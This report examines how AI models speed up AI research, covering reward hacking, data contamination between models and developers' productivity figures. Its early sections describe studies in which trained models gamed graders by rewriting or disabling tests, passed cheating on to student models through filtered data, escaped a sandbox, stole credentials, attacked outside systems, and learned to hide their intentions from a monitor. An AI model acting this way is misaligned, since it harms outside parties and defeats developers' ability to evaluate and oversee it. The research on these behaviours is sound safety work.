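Xiaomi reports that confirmed hacks stayed below 2 per cent of attempts throughout its final run, which allows up to 500 hacks in each training step of about 25,000 attempts. The model got no reward for these hacks in the groups where the grader caught them. The figure excludes undetected exploits, which training rewards.

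### What models learn from rewarded exploits

The most worrying experiment so far comes from Anthropic. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained an Opus-class model on 80 real production environments that they knew to be exploitable. They wanted to see what might have happened if Anthropic had not worked hard to prevent reward hacking in its normal training.

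The model learned much more than the 80 sets of tricks. In simulated cyber tests, it broke out of its sandbox (the closed-off area where it was supposed to work), stole credentials, and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it did this even after describing the target as real. It also gave advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack in the cyber tests.

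The model appeared well behaved when a test had no clear grader. The researchers found no evidence that it would sabotage research or pursue reward beyond the task at hand, so nothing suggests that it would deliberately corrupt a successor. But they concluded that ordinary behavioural tests make it very hard to detect anything wrong with the model. A company that accidentally produced such a model might well use it to work on the next model's training environments.

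Anthropic chose the exploitable environments deliberately, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often this happens in normal training. The researchers tentatively call reward hacking a plausible contributor to recent incidents in which AI agents attacked real systems.

Good values instilled beforehand don't seem to be enough protection. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained some copies of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a short constitution that included a rule never to game an evaluation. They then trained both these copies and the original model in coding environments that rewarded cheating. They measured the effect with tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating or using a special-case trick.

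On one set of these tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 per cent. The copies trained on the constitution also learned to cheat, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following it. On written tasks very different from the coding ones, those copies still cheated less than the original model, so the constitution had some lasting effect. But automatic monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating on the coding tasks.

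Some of what models learn about cheating carries over to new exploits. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, two models trained on examples of cheating found about 35 per cent of 13 new kinds of exploit when asked to look for them. When not asked, one still cheated in about a quarter of cases and the other in fewer than 5 per cent. A model's ability to exploit a grader is evidently different from its inclination to do so, and a developer would need to test for both.

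### Cheating that survives the filter

These experiments show a fault developing in one model. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a fault can pass from one model to another. Its task is an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the puzzle file and the test file, so it can pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target or rewriting the test so that everything passes.

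The teacher model, OpenAI's o4-mini, produced about 16,000 example solutions. The researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test, a common way to filter model-written data. About 1.2 per cent of these, fewer than 200, were cheats. The filter couldn't remove them because they passed the test.

When researchers trained eight smaller models by reinforcement learning alone, two learned to cheat and the other six got better at the puzzle. The researchers also had models imitate o4-mini's solutions before giving them the same reinforcement learning. Imitation introduced cheating in two models that had previously resisted it, and reinforcement learning then raised it to more than 96 per cent of the time.

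The method of cheating also passed from teacher to student. One of these two students cheated almost entirely by disabling the test, which its teacher had sometimes done. In contrast, a model that had discovered cheating without a teacher changed the puzzle's target.

Llama 3.1 8B, however, hardly cheated even after training on the same examples, and the researchers can't fully explain why. The models tested are far smaller than a frontier model, and the puzzle is so simple that a few lines of separate code can identify every cheat. A developer with such an independent check could have removed the bad examples before training, but real software tasks often don't have one this good.

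### Subliminal learning

Filtering would be harder still if a fault could pass through data that contained no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues reported such an effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers and trained a student model on the rest. The student often picked up the teacher's preference. In one case, the student of an owl-loving teacher named owls as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before training.

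Cloud and colleagues did not observe the effect when teacher and student started from different pretrained weights. Their explanation is that the teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it produces. A student with the same starting weights can most easily imitate these quirks by shifting its weights in the same direction as the teacher's, which also gives it the preference. In a network with different weights, the same quirks have no such connection to owls.

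A later study, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models. They used LoRA, which reduces the computation needed for training by adding a small set of new weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. In one model, a preference for wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent with the best LoRA setting. When they removed the standard introductory prompt that the model had seen in training, the figure fell to 12.9 per cent. When they trained all the model's weights, the effect disappeared. They could not examine the OpenAI training service on which Cloud and colleagues had found the effect most reliably, because OpenAI doesn't publish how it works.

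These findings are fairly reassuring for a successor pretrained from scratch. It starts from new random weights, so the hidden quirks in its predecessor's text should not affect it. But companies sometimes make several models from one pretraining run, and a later one could be trained on an earlier one's output, which would meet the base-model condition. It would therefore help to know which models share a pretraining run. Anthropic's summary for Opus 5 lists model dependencies as "not applicable", which presumably rules out an earlier commercial model as its base but may not rule out an unreleased one.

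A new base model also doesn't protect against faults that are visible in the text. Student models from a different company, with different weights, still learned o4-mini's cheats because they could copy them.

### Does training on model output degrade models?

An older worry was that models would get worse if they trained on too much text from other models. The best-known account is a 2024 *Nature* paper on "model collapse" by Shumailov and colleagues, who trained each model in a series on text from the one before. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced increasingly repetitive or meaningless text.

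Simple sampling explains the first part. If one document in every 1,000 mentions some obscure fact, and the next model trains on 1,000 documents drawn at random, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions it. A model that wasn't trained on the fact can't pass it on, so the loss is permanent, and other facts will disappear in later rounds.

The main reply is that developers keep the human text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that adding synthetic data to the original data in each generation, instead of replacing the original, avoided the collapse. In the example, every new model's training data would still include the obscure fact, even if earlier models had forgotten it.

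Current practice is much closer to the second version. Opus 5's training data includes web pages that Anthropic collected up to July 2026, licensed material and text from physical books. For Fable 5, Anthropic removed duplicates and used classifiers to filter the data. Xiaomi also uses web pages, books and academic papers in pretraining. Much of its machine-made material comes after pretraining, as tasks and attempts at them.

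Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own output, but it can still improve the model because test results show which attempts worked, which the model did not know. A model that judges its own attempts with nothing else to go on lacks this outside information. Chen and colleagues trace collapse and shrinking variety to this kind of weak evaluation. The concern about synthetic text has therefore largely become a concern about graders. Developers can avoid the old kind of collapse and still train a model to repeat whatever its grader mistakenly approves.

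### When faults compound along with capability

A fault can build up over generations if it passes the same checks as good work, if the successor also earns reward for it, and if that successor then prepares the next model's training. Khalifa and colleagues demonstrated the first two conditions in a toy setting. They tested only one handover and did not use the cheating students as teachers. If they had, using the same filter, nearly all of the worst students' passing examples would have been cheats, compared with 1.2 per cent of o4-mini's.

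A more capable model gains less from cheating on the same tasks. If the model in the worked example improved until its honest attempts succeeded 80 per cent of the time, the exploit's advantage would shrink from 4.5 times to about 1.1 times. Catching 12 per cent of exploits would be enough to make cheating less rewarding than honest attempts. But developers replace tasks that a model has mastered with harder ones. Xiaomi, for instance, filters out groups in which every attempt gets the same result, since they leave nothing to compare. Training therefore concentrates on tasks that the model often fails, where an exploit gives the largest advantage.

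So the outcome depends on whether detection improves as fast as the exploits do. The automated checkers also improve with each model, and Xiaomi's hack agent found many hacking routes that its engineers had not seen during training. But Qi and colleagues expect reward hacking to become harder to remove as models get smarter. Punishing the exploits that a monitor catches can also backfire. Khursheed and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning learned to hide its intentions.

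The risk is greatest when one model, or several with the same blind spots, writes the tasks, looks for exploits and scores the attempts. None of these steps can then supply the missing information. It can come from an old fix written by a human, a confirmed crash report or an expert who reads a sample of the attempts, because errors in these sources are less likely to match the model's. A developer that instead measures its successor with the graders that trained it could mistake the rising pass rate in the table for faster progress.

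## Reading the developers' figures on automated research

Few of the models' contributions are as easy to identify as a faster kernel. To judge the rest, outsiders rely on company-wide figures, which the developers nearly always compile themselves. Some of these figures measure activity: how much code the models write, how long they run, and what they cost. Others measure how often a model succeeds at a task, or how much of a job it does without people. The claim that each model speeds up work on its successor depends instead on research results, such as how fast algorithmic efficiency is rising.

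### Code shares and code volumes

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that staff merged into the company's shared codebase in May. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90 per cent or more, but they were including scripts and experimental code, whereas the 80 per cent covers only lines merged to production. The 80 per cent figure may be slightly too low, because Anthropic can't trace every line that Claude wrote and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools.

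Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports a higher figure from the later filing for Anthropic's stock-market listing: Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of contributions to the codebase in September. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing doesn't define a contribution. It could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, so the rise since May may partly reflect a different way of counting.

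Shares also become hard to interpret as they approach 100 per cent. If people kept writing the same amount of code, a rise in Claude's share from 80 to 90 per cent would mean that it had gone from writing four lines for each line people wrote to writing nine.

In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. The figure covers all of Google's software, so it is a poor guide to how much AI contributes to the work on Gemini.

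Anthropic publishes code volumes as well as shares. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Lines per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. They began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. The timing is fairly good evidence that Claude caused the rise. According to the filing, the daily volume per engineer in the three months to the end of September was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

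This doesn't mean that engineers get 45 times as much done. Anthropic called the earlier 8x "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Some of the new code is for jobs nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's customer interface a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Customers benefited, but without Claude the company would probably have left most of those bugs unfixed, and the next model would not have arrived any later.

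The share and the volume are also hard to reconcile. If an engineer's output in 2024 counts as 1, it was 45 in the summer of 2026, and the 10 per cent that Claude did not write comes to 4.5. Engineers who now mostly direct and review Claude can hardly be typing more than four times as much as they did in 2024. Either Claude's share was well above 90 per cent, or the remainder is largely automatically generated code and lines by Claude that the company failed to trace. In both cases, lines of code have lost most of the connection to human effort that made them a rough measure of progress.

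### Running time and spending

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a post from 6 September 2026, measures how long the company's agents run. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the people worked.

OpenAI's average is roughly what it would get on a weekday if each researcher kept one agent running day and night, since 24 hours of running time count as three eight-hour agent-workdays. The figure can sound like three extra researchers for every human one, as Jungco (2026) observes in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, but an agent that spends the night on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem.

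OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of inference compute a day in mid-August, at the prices customers pay, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If running time is as uneven as spending, a minority of heavy users accounts for much of the 3.1 average. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build its infrastructure or manage its projects.

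Anthropic's equivalent is the value of its internal Claude usage, again at customer prices. In April 2026, this value first exceeded the company's monthly staff costs, excluding share-based pay. It grew more than 250-fold between January and September, equivalent to doubling every month. Some of the growth may come from staff switching to models with higher prices, which raises the value without any extra work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that at any one time in August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform.

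Anthropic tells investors that this internal usage compounds, "continuously accelerating our pace of development". This is the claim about successors, made by a company that is trying to sell shares. The usage figure can't support the claim because it measures what goes into the research. A developer could double its spending on agents every month while getting less research from each extra dollar.

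Some of OpenAI's other data come closer to measuring what the agents accomplish. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown a lot, and that alone could explain much of the rise. Researchers also ask one another for technical help less often. Posts fell in one of the main internal support channels, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. The decline in requests is modest evidence but hard to explain away, since researchers would presumably still be asking for help if their agents couldn't fix their problems.

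OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a classification from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases and more than sixty tasks. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction. That fraction is weak evidence that agents contribute little to planning, because OpenAI counted tokens, and a decision to abandon a project can take one sentence while a program takes thousands of lines. It is consistent, though, with OpenAI's statement that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

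### Successful sessions

Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks that staff gave it reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. These tasks have no clear specification, and the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Another Claude judges each session and counts it as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections.

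The rise is too large to dismiss, but the tasks changed over time. Staff choose which tasks to give Claude, and they learn from experience which ones it can handle. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can move the rate in the short term. Giving each new model the same set of old tasks would help distinguish improvements in the models from improvements in how staff delegate.

A rate of 76 per cent is also less impressive over a whole project. If a project consisted of five such tasks, and success on each were independent, Claude would complete all five without a correction about a quarter of the time. A researcher who steps in when something goes wrong can rescue most of the other projects, which is one reason people and agents together can be much faster even though agents alone are still unreliable.

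OpenAI's figures give some idea of how often such rescues happen. In the same post, the company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI defined this goal itself and made its own judgment that it had met it. Its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

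The two companies' success rates can't be compared, because OpenAI counts successes in which a person stepped in and Anthropic doesn't. Suppose, as an invented example, that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 70 per cent of such tasks and people stepped in on half of those successes. OpenAI would report 70 per cent, but the rate under Anthropic's rule would be 35 per cent.

OpenAI's classifier also leaves out tasks whose outcome it couldn't determine. Many of those are probably exploratory, since it is easier to tell whether an agent fixed a bug than whether it understood a puzzling result. Both companies' figures also count an agent as successful if it did what it was asked, even if the experiment it ran was worthless.

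### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tried to measure judgement directly by testing whether Claude can choose a better next step than a researcher did. It looked at real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher was investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. From these it picked 129 moments where the researcher pursued a direction that led the session off track before it recovered.

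Each model saw only the work from before the detour and proposed what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time. Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so a score of 50 per cent here doesn't mean that a model is as good as a researcher. Even Mythos Preview failed to beat these known missteps in over a third of cases. Anthropic discloses this selection and uses the human choice as a baseline for comparing models.

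The company also ran a control to check whether the judge simply preferred Claude's suggestions. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's move had been strong, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 per cent of the time, so it wasn't approving everything Claude proposed. In the remaining cases, a model may have suggested the same good move as the researcher rather than a worse one.

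Combining the two results gives a rough sense of how Claude would do over a whole session. If a quarter of a researcher's decisions were detours and the rest were strong moves, Claude would have the better idea about 31 per cent of the time. It would have the better idea in most decisions only if more than two thirds of them were detours. Many real decisions are neither, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how misleading the 64 per cent figure is without the control.

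Hindsight may account for part of the gap between 64 and 20 per cent. The judge knew how the researcher's step had turned out, but nobody had tried the model's alternative. This makes a failed human step look worse and a successful one look better. The comparison between Claude models is more reliable because every model was tested on the same moments, with the same hindsight problem. But with only 129 moments, sampling error alone means the true value for Mythos Preview could be anywhere between about 56 and 72 per cent.

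Claude probably got better at this kind of decision over those months, but the decisions were all small. In each session, a person had already chosen the question and started the investigation. A model could become excellent at diagnosing crashed runs without being able to help decide which runs to start.

### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The Anthropic R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. The upper half of the scale matters most here:

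- **AL3, "collaborates":** AI does large portions of a task under close human direction.
- **AL4, "leads":** AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- **AL5:** AI identifies a problem, decides what to do about it, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it, all without human involvement.

By August, Claude led 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and Claude had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

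IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. It sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, with 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then researched how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude assigned the level of AI contribution.

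This is more systematic than a staff survey, and it covers work that never produces code. But the sharp rise depends partly on where the line between AL3 and AL4 falls. Claude might have needed detailed directions for a task in February but only a short prompt in August. If many tasks crossed the line at about the same time, the index would jump even if Claude had improved steadily. Moving a task across the line might also save little time if Claude was already doing most of it.

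The result also depends on the rater. At least 64 per cent of the work is rated AL3, one level below "leads", so small errors in Claude's favour would have a large effect. If Claude really led 13 per cent of the work, and the rater wrongly promoted one in six AL3 tasks, the index would show 26 per cent. Using a separate Claude as rater doesn't remove this risk, because both models could apply the same standard for what counts as leading.

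The February figure partly eases this worry. If Anthropic used the same method in both months, a rater that was consistently generous to Claude would probably have rated more than 1 per cent of the work as led by AI in February. So the direction of change is more believable than the exact level. A simple check would be to have people outside Anthropic rate a random sample of the tasks.

The index also doesn't measure how much a task matters. Leading the cleanup of a dataset is a very different contribution from leading the choice of what the next model should be, and the 26 per cent could consist almost entirely of tasks like dataset cleanup. OpenAI's finding about high-level planning suggests this is the likelier pattern, though it comes from a different company.

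### What counts as a result

All these figures could rise without the next model arriving any sooner. A measure of results would look something like a series of dated gains in algorithmic efficiency, with an estimate of how large they would have been without AI. According to Infobae, Anthropic's filing credits the company's feedback loop with improving "compute multipliers", advances that let it train and run models with fewer resources, but Infobae's account gives no figure for them.

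METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to a published result. It followed the 11-week review behind METR's estimate that the pace had doubled. METR compared how fast scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose before and after October 2025. Scores have since risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports.

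Unlike lines of code, METR's 1.9x figure measures the models that the research produces. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator thezvi, reports that Anthropic's own estimate was at least 1.5x in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. The estimate was 1.7x in the later card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher than that because it added newer, unreleased Anthropic models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The apparent acceleration from 1.5x to 1.7x to 1.9x over a few weeks therefore partly reflects a change in the data.

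*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that it falls to 1.4x when models from other companies are included. At 1.1x, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. The drop to 1.4x could mean that Anthropic sped up more than the field as a whole, perhaps partly by catching up in areas where others had been ahead.

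METR raises two further doubts. The index consists of tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. METR also says the estimate could turn out too low, because automating more of the research could speed up progress further.

METR is confident that training compute was not growing faster than before, which rules out one obvious cause other than AI. Anthropic's redactions make the rest hard to check. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, agreed with many of the findings and wrote, "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much." In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised the company's own analysis "in the coming weeks". He defended the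 redactions as a way to avoid giving other developers a road map.

The table sorts the main figures by what they measure. It leaves out staff members' estimates of their own output because those are opinions. The latest estimates, from informal polls in October, average about 12x, and METR considers them very weak evidence.

| | Activity | Task success | Autonomy | Research results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
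| Google, October 2024 | Over 25% of new code | – | – | – |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Over 80% of merged code; 8x code per engineer | 76% of the most open-ended sessions; better next step at 64% of detours and about 20% of strong moves; 52x in the small-model speed test | – | – |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday; over $600 a day for the median researcher | Rising success rates, with no single headline figure | Over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks needed intervention | – |
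| Anthropic's automation index, September 2026 | – | – | Claude leads 26% of the work and does none of it fully autonomously | – |
| Anthropic's stock-market filing, autumn 2026 | Over 90% of code contributions; 45x code per engineer; 250-fold growth in internal usage | – | – | – |
| METR, November 2026 | – | – | – | Anthropic's benchmark scores rising 1.9x as fast as before October 2025 |

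## Converting more output into faster research

The output speed-up (how many times more work a person produces with AI than without it) tends to be larger than the research speed-up (how many times faster algorithmic efficiency improves because of AI). If AI lets an engineer produce four times as much work, the extra work first has to shorten whole projects. The faster projects then have to raise algorithmic efficiency, which also takes computing power. Some of the gain is usually lost in these steps, so the company's research becomes less than four times as fast.

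### The steps that stay slow

Amdahl's law quantifies the first loss. If AI makes a share *p* of the work run *s* times faster, the whole runs 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Suppose a ten-week project has eight weeks of coding and two of other work, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The coding now takes 0.8 weeks, so the project takes 2.8 weeks and runs about 3.6 times faster. Even if the coding took no time, the other two weeks would remain, so the project could never run more than 5 times faster.

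In the 2.8-week project, the steps that AI didn't speed up take 71 per cent of the time. Making the coding twenty times faster instead of ten would save only two more working days, while halving the time for the other steps would save a week.

Anthropic ran into this limit when its staff began merging more code and human review became a new bottleneck. If an engineer spent 10 per cent of the week on review in 2024 (an invented figure), reviewing eight times as much code with the same care would take 80 per cent of the week. Reviewing 45 times as much, the volume Anthropic reported for the summer of 2026, would take four and a half weeks of work each week. At that volume, either machines do most of the reviewing or people read much less carefully.

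An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they go into Anthropic's codebase. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs, so Claude can catch some mistakes that people don't. Before removing human reviewers, the company would also need to know how many mistakes people catch that Claude misses.

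The slow steps can change, although they are fixed in Amdahl's law. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do. Anthropic's staff now have far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, and sorting through them is work of this kind. In another of the workshop's models, each bottleneck is temporary because AI becomes able to do the slow steps too, and the automated reviewer is a small example of this.

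### What staff estimate

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4x as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so the answers should exclude projects they took on just because Claude made them easier.

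Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have considered their own biases or the details of the question, and METR's research had shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The company still finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

It also matters what "4x" means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responds to a similar figure in the model's system card and sets out several possible meanings:

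- **Everyone works faster.** AI is as useful as having all staff do everything at four times the speed, including meetings and thinking.
- **The company has more staff.** AI is as useful as having four times as many people with the same mix of skills. This is worth much less, because extra people can't speed up steps that have to happen one after another.
- **The current work would take longer.** Without AI, last week's work would have taken four times as long. This can include work that nobody would have bothered to do without AI.

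Redwood Research guessed that the speed-up in the first sense was only about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. It had low confidence in these numbers, but expected well-informed Anthropic staff to put the speed-up closer to 1.5x than to 4x. Cunningham and colleagues also call the 4x "very likely" an overestimate, and cite a METR survey of technical workers in which reported gains ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

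In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. Its reasons included the small sample, Anthropic's framing of the survey and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

The estimates have still kept rising. The 12x average from October's informal polls was double the 6x that staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. Staff answered these polls on Slack with little effort, so the rise from 4x to 6x to 12x suggests that they find each model more useful than the last, but it is a less reliable measure of how much faster they work.

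### What trials measure

METR's trials are the main reason to distrust such estimates. In its 2025 trial, METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task, and found that AI slowed them down. METR (2026) reported results for newer AI tools. The right-hand column of the table converts the change in time taken into a speed-up.

| | Change in time per task | Confidence interval | Speed-up |
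|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Later study, developers from the original trial | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Later study, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

The later results lean towards a speed-up, but both intervals include zero effect. Even the most favourable end of the intervals, 38 per cent less time, is only a 1.6x speed-up.

The later study probably missed much of the benefit, though. It lost some developers and tasks because people expected AI to speed up that work. METR thinks late-2025 AI probably made open-source developers faster, and that the gain could be much higher for the work missing from its study.

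METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now run several agents at once, which makes speed-ups harder to measure. If an engineer runs four agents at once, and each takes four hours on a task the engineer could have done by hand in four hours, the engineer's output quadruples, but a trial that times each task finds no speed-up. Anthropic's poll and METR's trials could therefore both be right. They also covered different generations of AI and different kinds of software.

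Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity far more than software releases. Amdahl's law would predict this gap if testing, reviewing and deciding what to ship had sped up less than coding.

### From labour to progress

Suppose the 4x is real, and research labour really does become four times as productive. Research also needs chips to run experiments on, and AI doesn't make those more plentiful. A common way to allow for this is to give each input a weight, with the weights adding up to 1:

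research speed = labour^*w* × compute^(1 − *w*)

If labour has a weight of one third and compute stays the same, quadrupling labour multiplies research speed by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

The one-third weight on labour is based on its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its budget as efficiently as possible, an input's share of the cost equals its elasticity, the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1 per cent. They cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. The weight is less accurate if the company budgets inefficiently, and it goes out of date as spending on chips grows. The formula also assumes that extra labour can partly make up for a shortage of chips, which is disputed.

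Redwood Research prefers a weight of 0.55 for labour but considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. At 0.55, quadrupling labour makes research about 2.1 times as fast.

Overall AI progress speeds up by less than research does, because models also improve when developers train them with more computing power, and faster research doesn't speed up that part. Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and a third to larger training runs. The overall speed-up is therefore two thirds of the research speed-up plus one third. The table applies this to three estimates of the labour speed-up.

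| Speed-up of research labour | Research speed-up (weight 1/3) | Overall progress (weight 1/3) | Research speed-up (weight 0.55) | Overall progress (weight 0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55x, Redwood Research's guess for Mythos Preview | 1.2x | 1.1x | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| 4x, Anthropic's March poll | 1.6x | 1.4x | 2.1x | 1.8x |
| 12x, Anthropic's October polls | 2.3x | 1.9x | 3.9x | 2.9x |

METR's measurements give a rough check on the last row. If AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the 1.9x acceleration, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7x. That requires a labour speed-up of about 4x if labour has a weight of 0.55, and about 9x if it has a weight of one third. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because METR's comparison period already included some help from AI, while the polls asked for a comparison with no AI. The 12x may still be too high, but it isn't absurd if the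 weight of labour is low.

The weight matters even more when a company estimates how far it is from a dangerous pace. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress in this way would take "roughly an order of magnitude" more uplift than it had observed. If it had observed 4x, that means about 40x. The one-third weight gives about 16x. Redwood Research puts the figure at about 5x and says a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about 8x. A company whose staff had become 12 times as productive would therefore have passed the threshold by the last two estimates but not by the first two.

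### Agents that run a whole project

These conversions assume that people still coordinate the research. In April 2026, Anthropic tested what happens when they don't by giving a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with one another.

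Results on this problem are easy to score. A method's score is the share of the gap it closes between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. If the weak supervisor's accuracy were 60 per cent and the strong model's 80, a method that reached 70 would have closed half the gap.

Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week, which is about 80 hours of combined work if they kept normal hours. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours, ten times as long, for about $18,000 of compute. That is cheap at $22.50 an hour, and a company could run many agents in parallel.

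However, the agents' result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models". A method that raises the score in a small test but doesn't help a frontier model adds nothing to the successor. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents had a clear score to raise and could keep trying variations until something worked, as they do when speeding up a kernel. The experiment is good evidence that agents can do a lot of research work without supervision, but much weaker evidence that this work would speed up progress.

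Agents did less well in an outside test. In two case studies that Kirgis and colleagues reported in July 2026, agents did all the engineering for unpublished research questions, and the original researchers rejected both results.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but doubts that even fully autonomous self-improvement would lead to an explosion. He estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. According to Noahpinion's summary in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, one of Naam's main arguments is that OpenAI's data on its own research tasks show AI automating only short chunks of the research process.

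That is a fair description of agents that usually need help with tasks of four to eight hours. The output speed-up can still be large. If a person spends half an hour helping an agent with a six-hour task, the task takes a twelfth of the human time it used to. Naam's point is a stronger objection to the idea that research could soon run without people. A project made of many such tasks needs somebody available whenever one task leads into the next, and an agent that gets stuck in the evening may wait until morning for help.

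### Whether choosing the problem is the limit

Both sides of this argument broadly agree that models are better at carrying out research than at deciding what to research, but they differ on how much that matters.

Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers "scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again", which Anthropic says Claude is good at. It argues that even if Claude never develops good research judgement, the result would still be "compounding acceleration", because people could spend most of their time on the single-digit percentage of the work that sets direction.

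Amdahl's law supports the acceleration but not the compounding. If setting direction is 5 per cent of the work and gets no faster, research labour can become at most 20 times as productive. At 9 per cent, the limit is about 11 times. Those would be enormous gains, but once a company neared the limit, a better model would hardly help. For the gains to keep compounding, models would have to take over some of the direction-setting or help people do it better.

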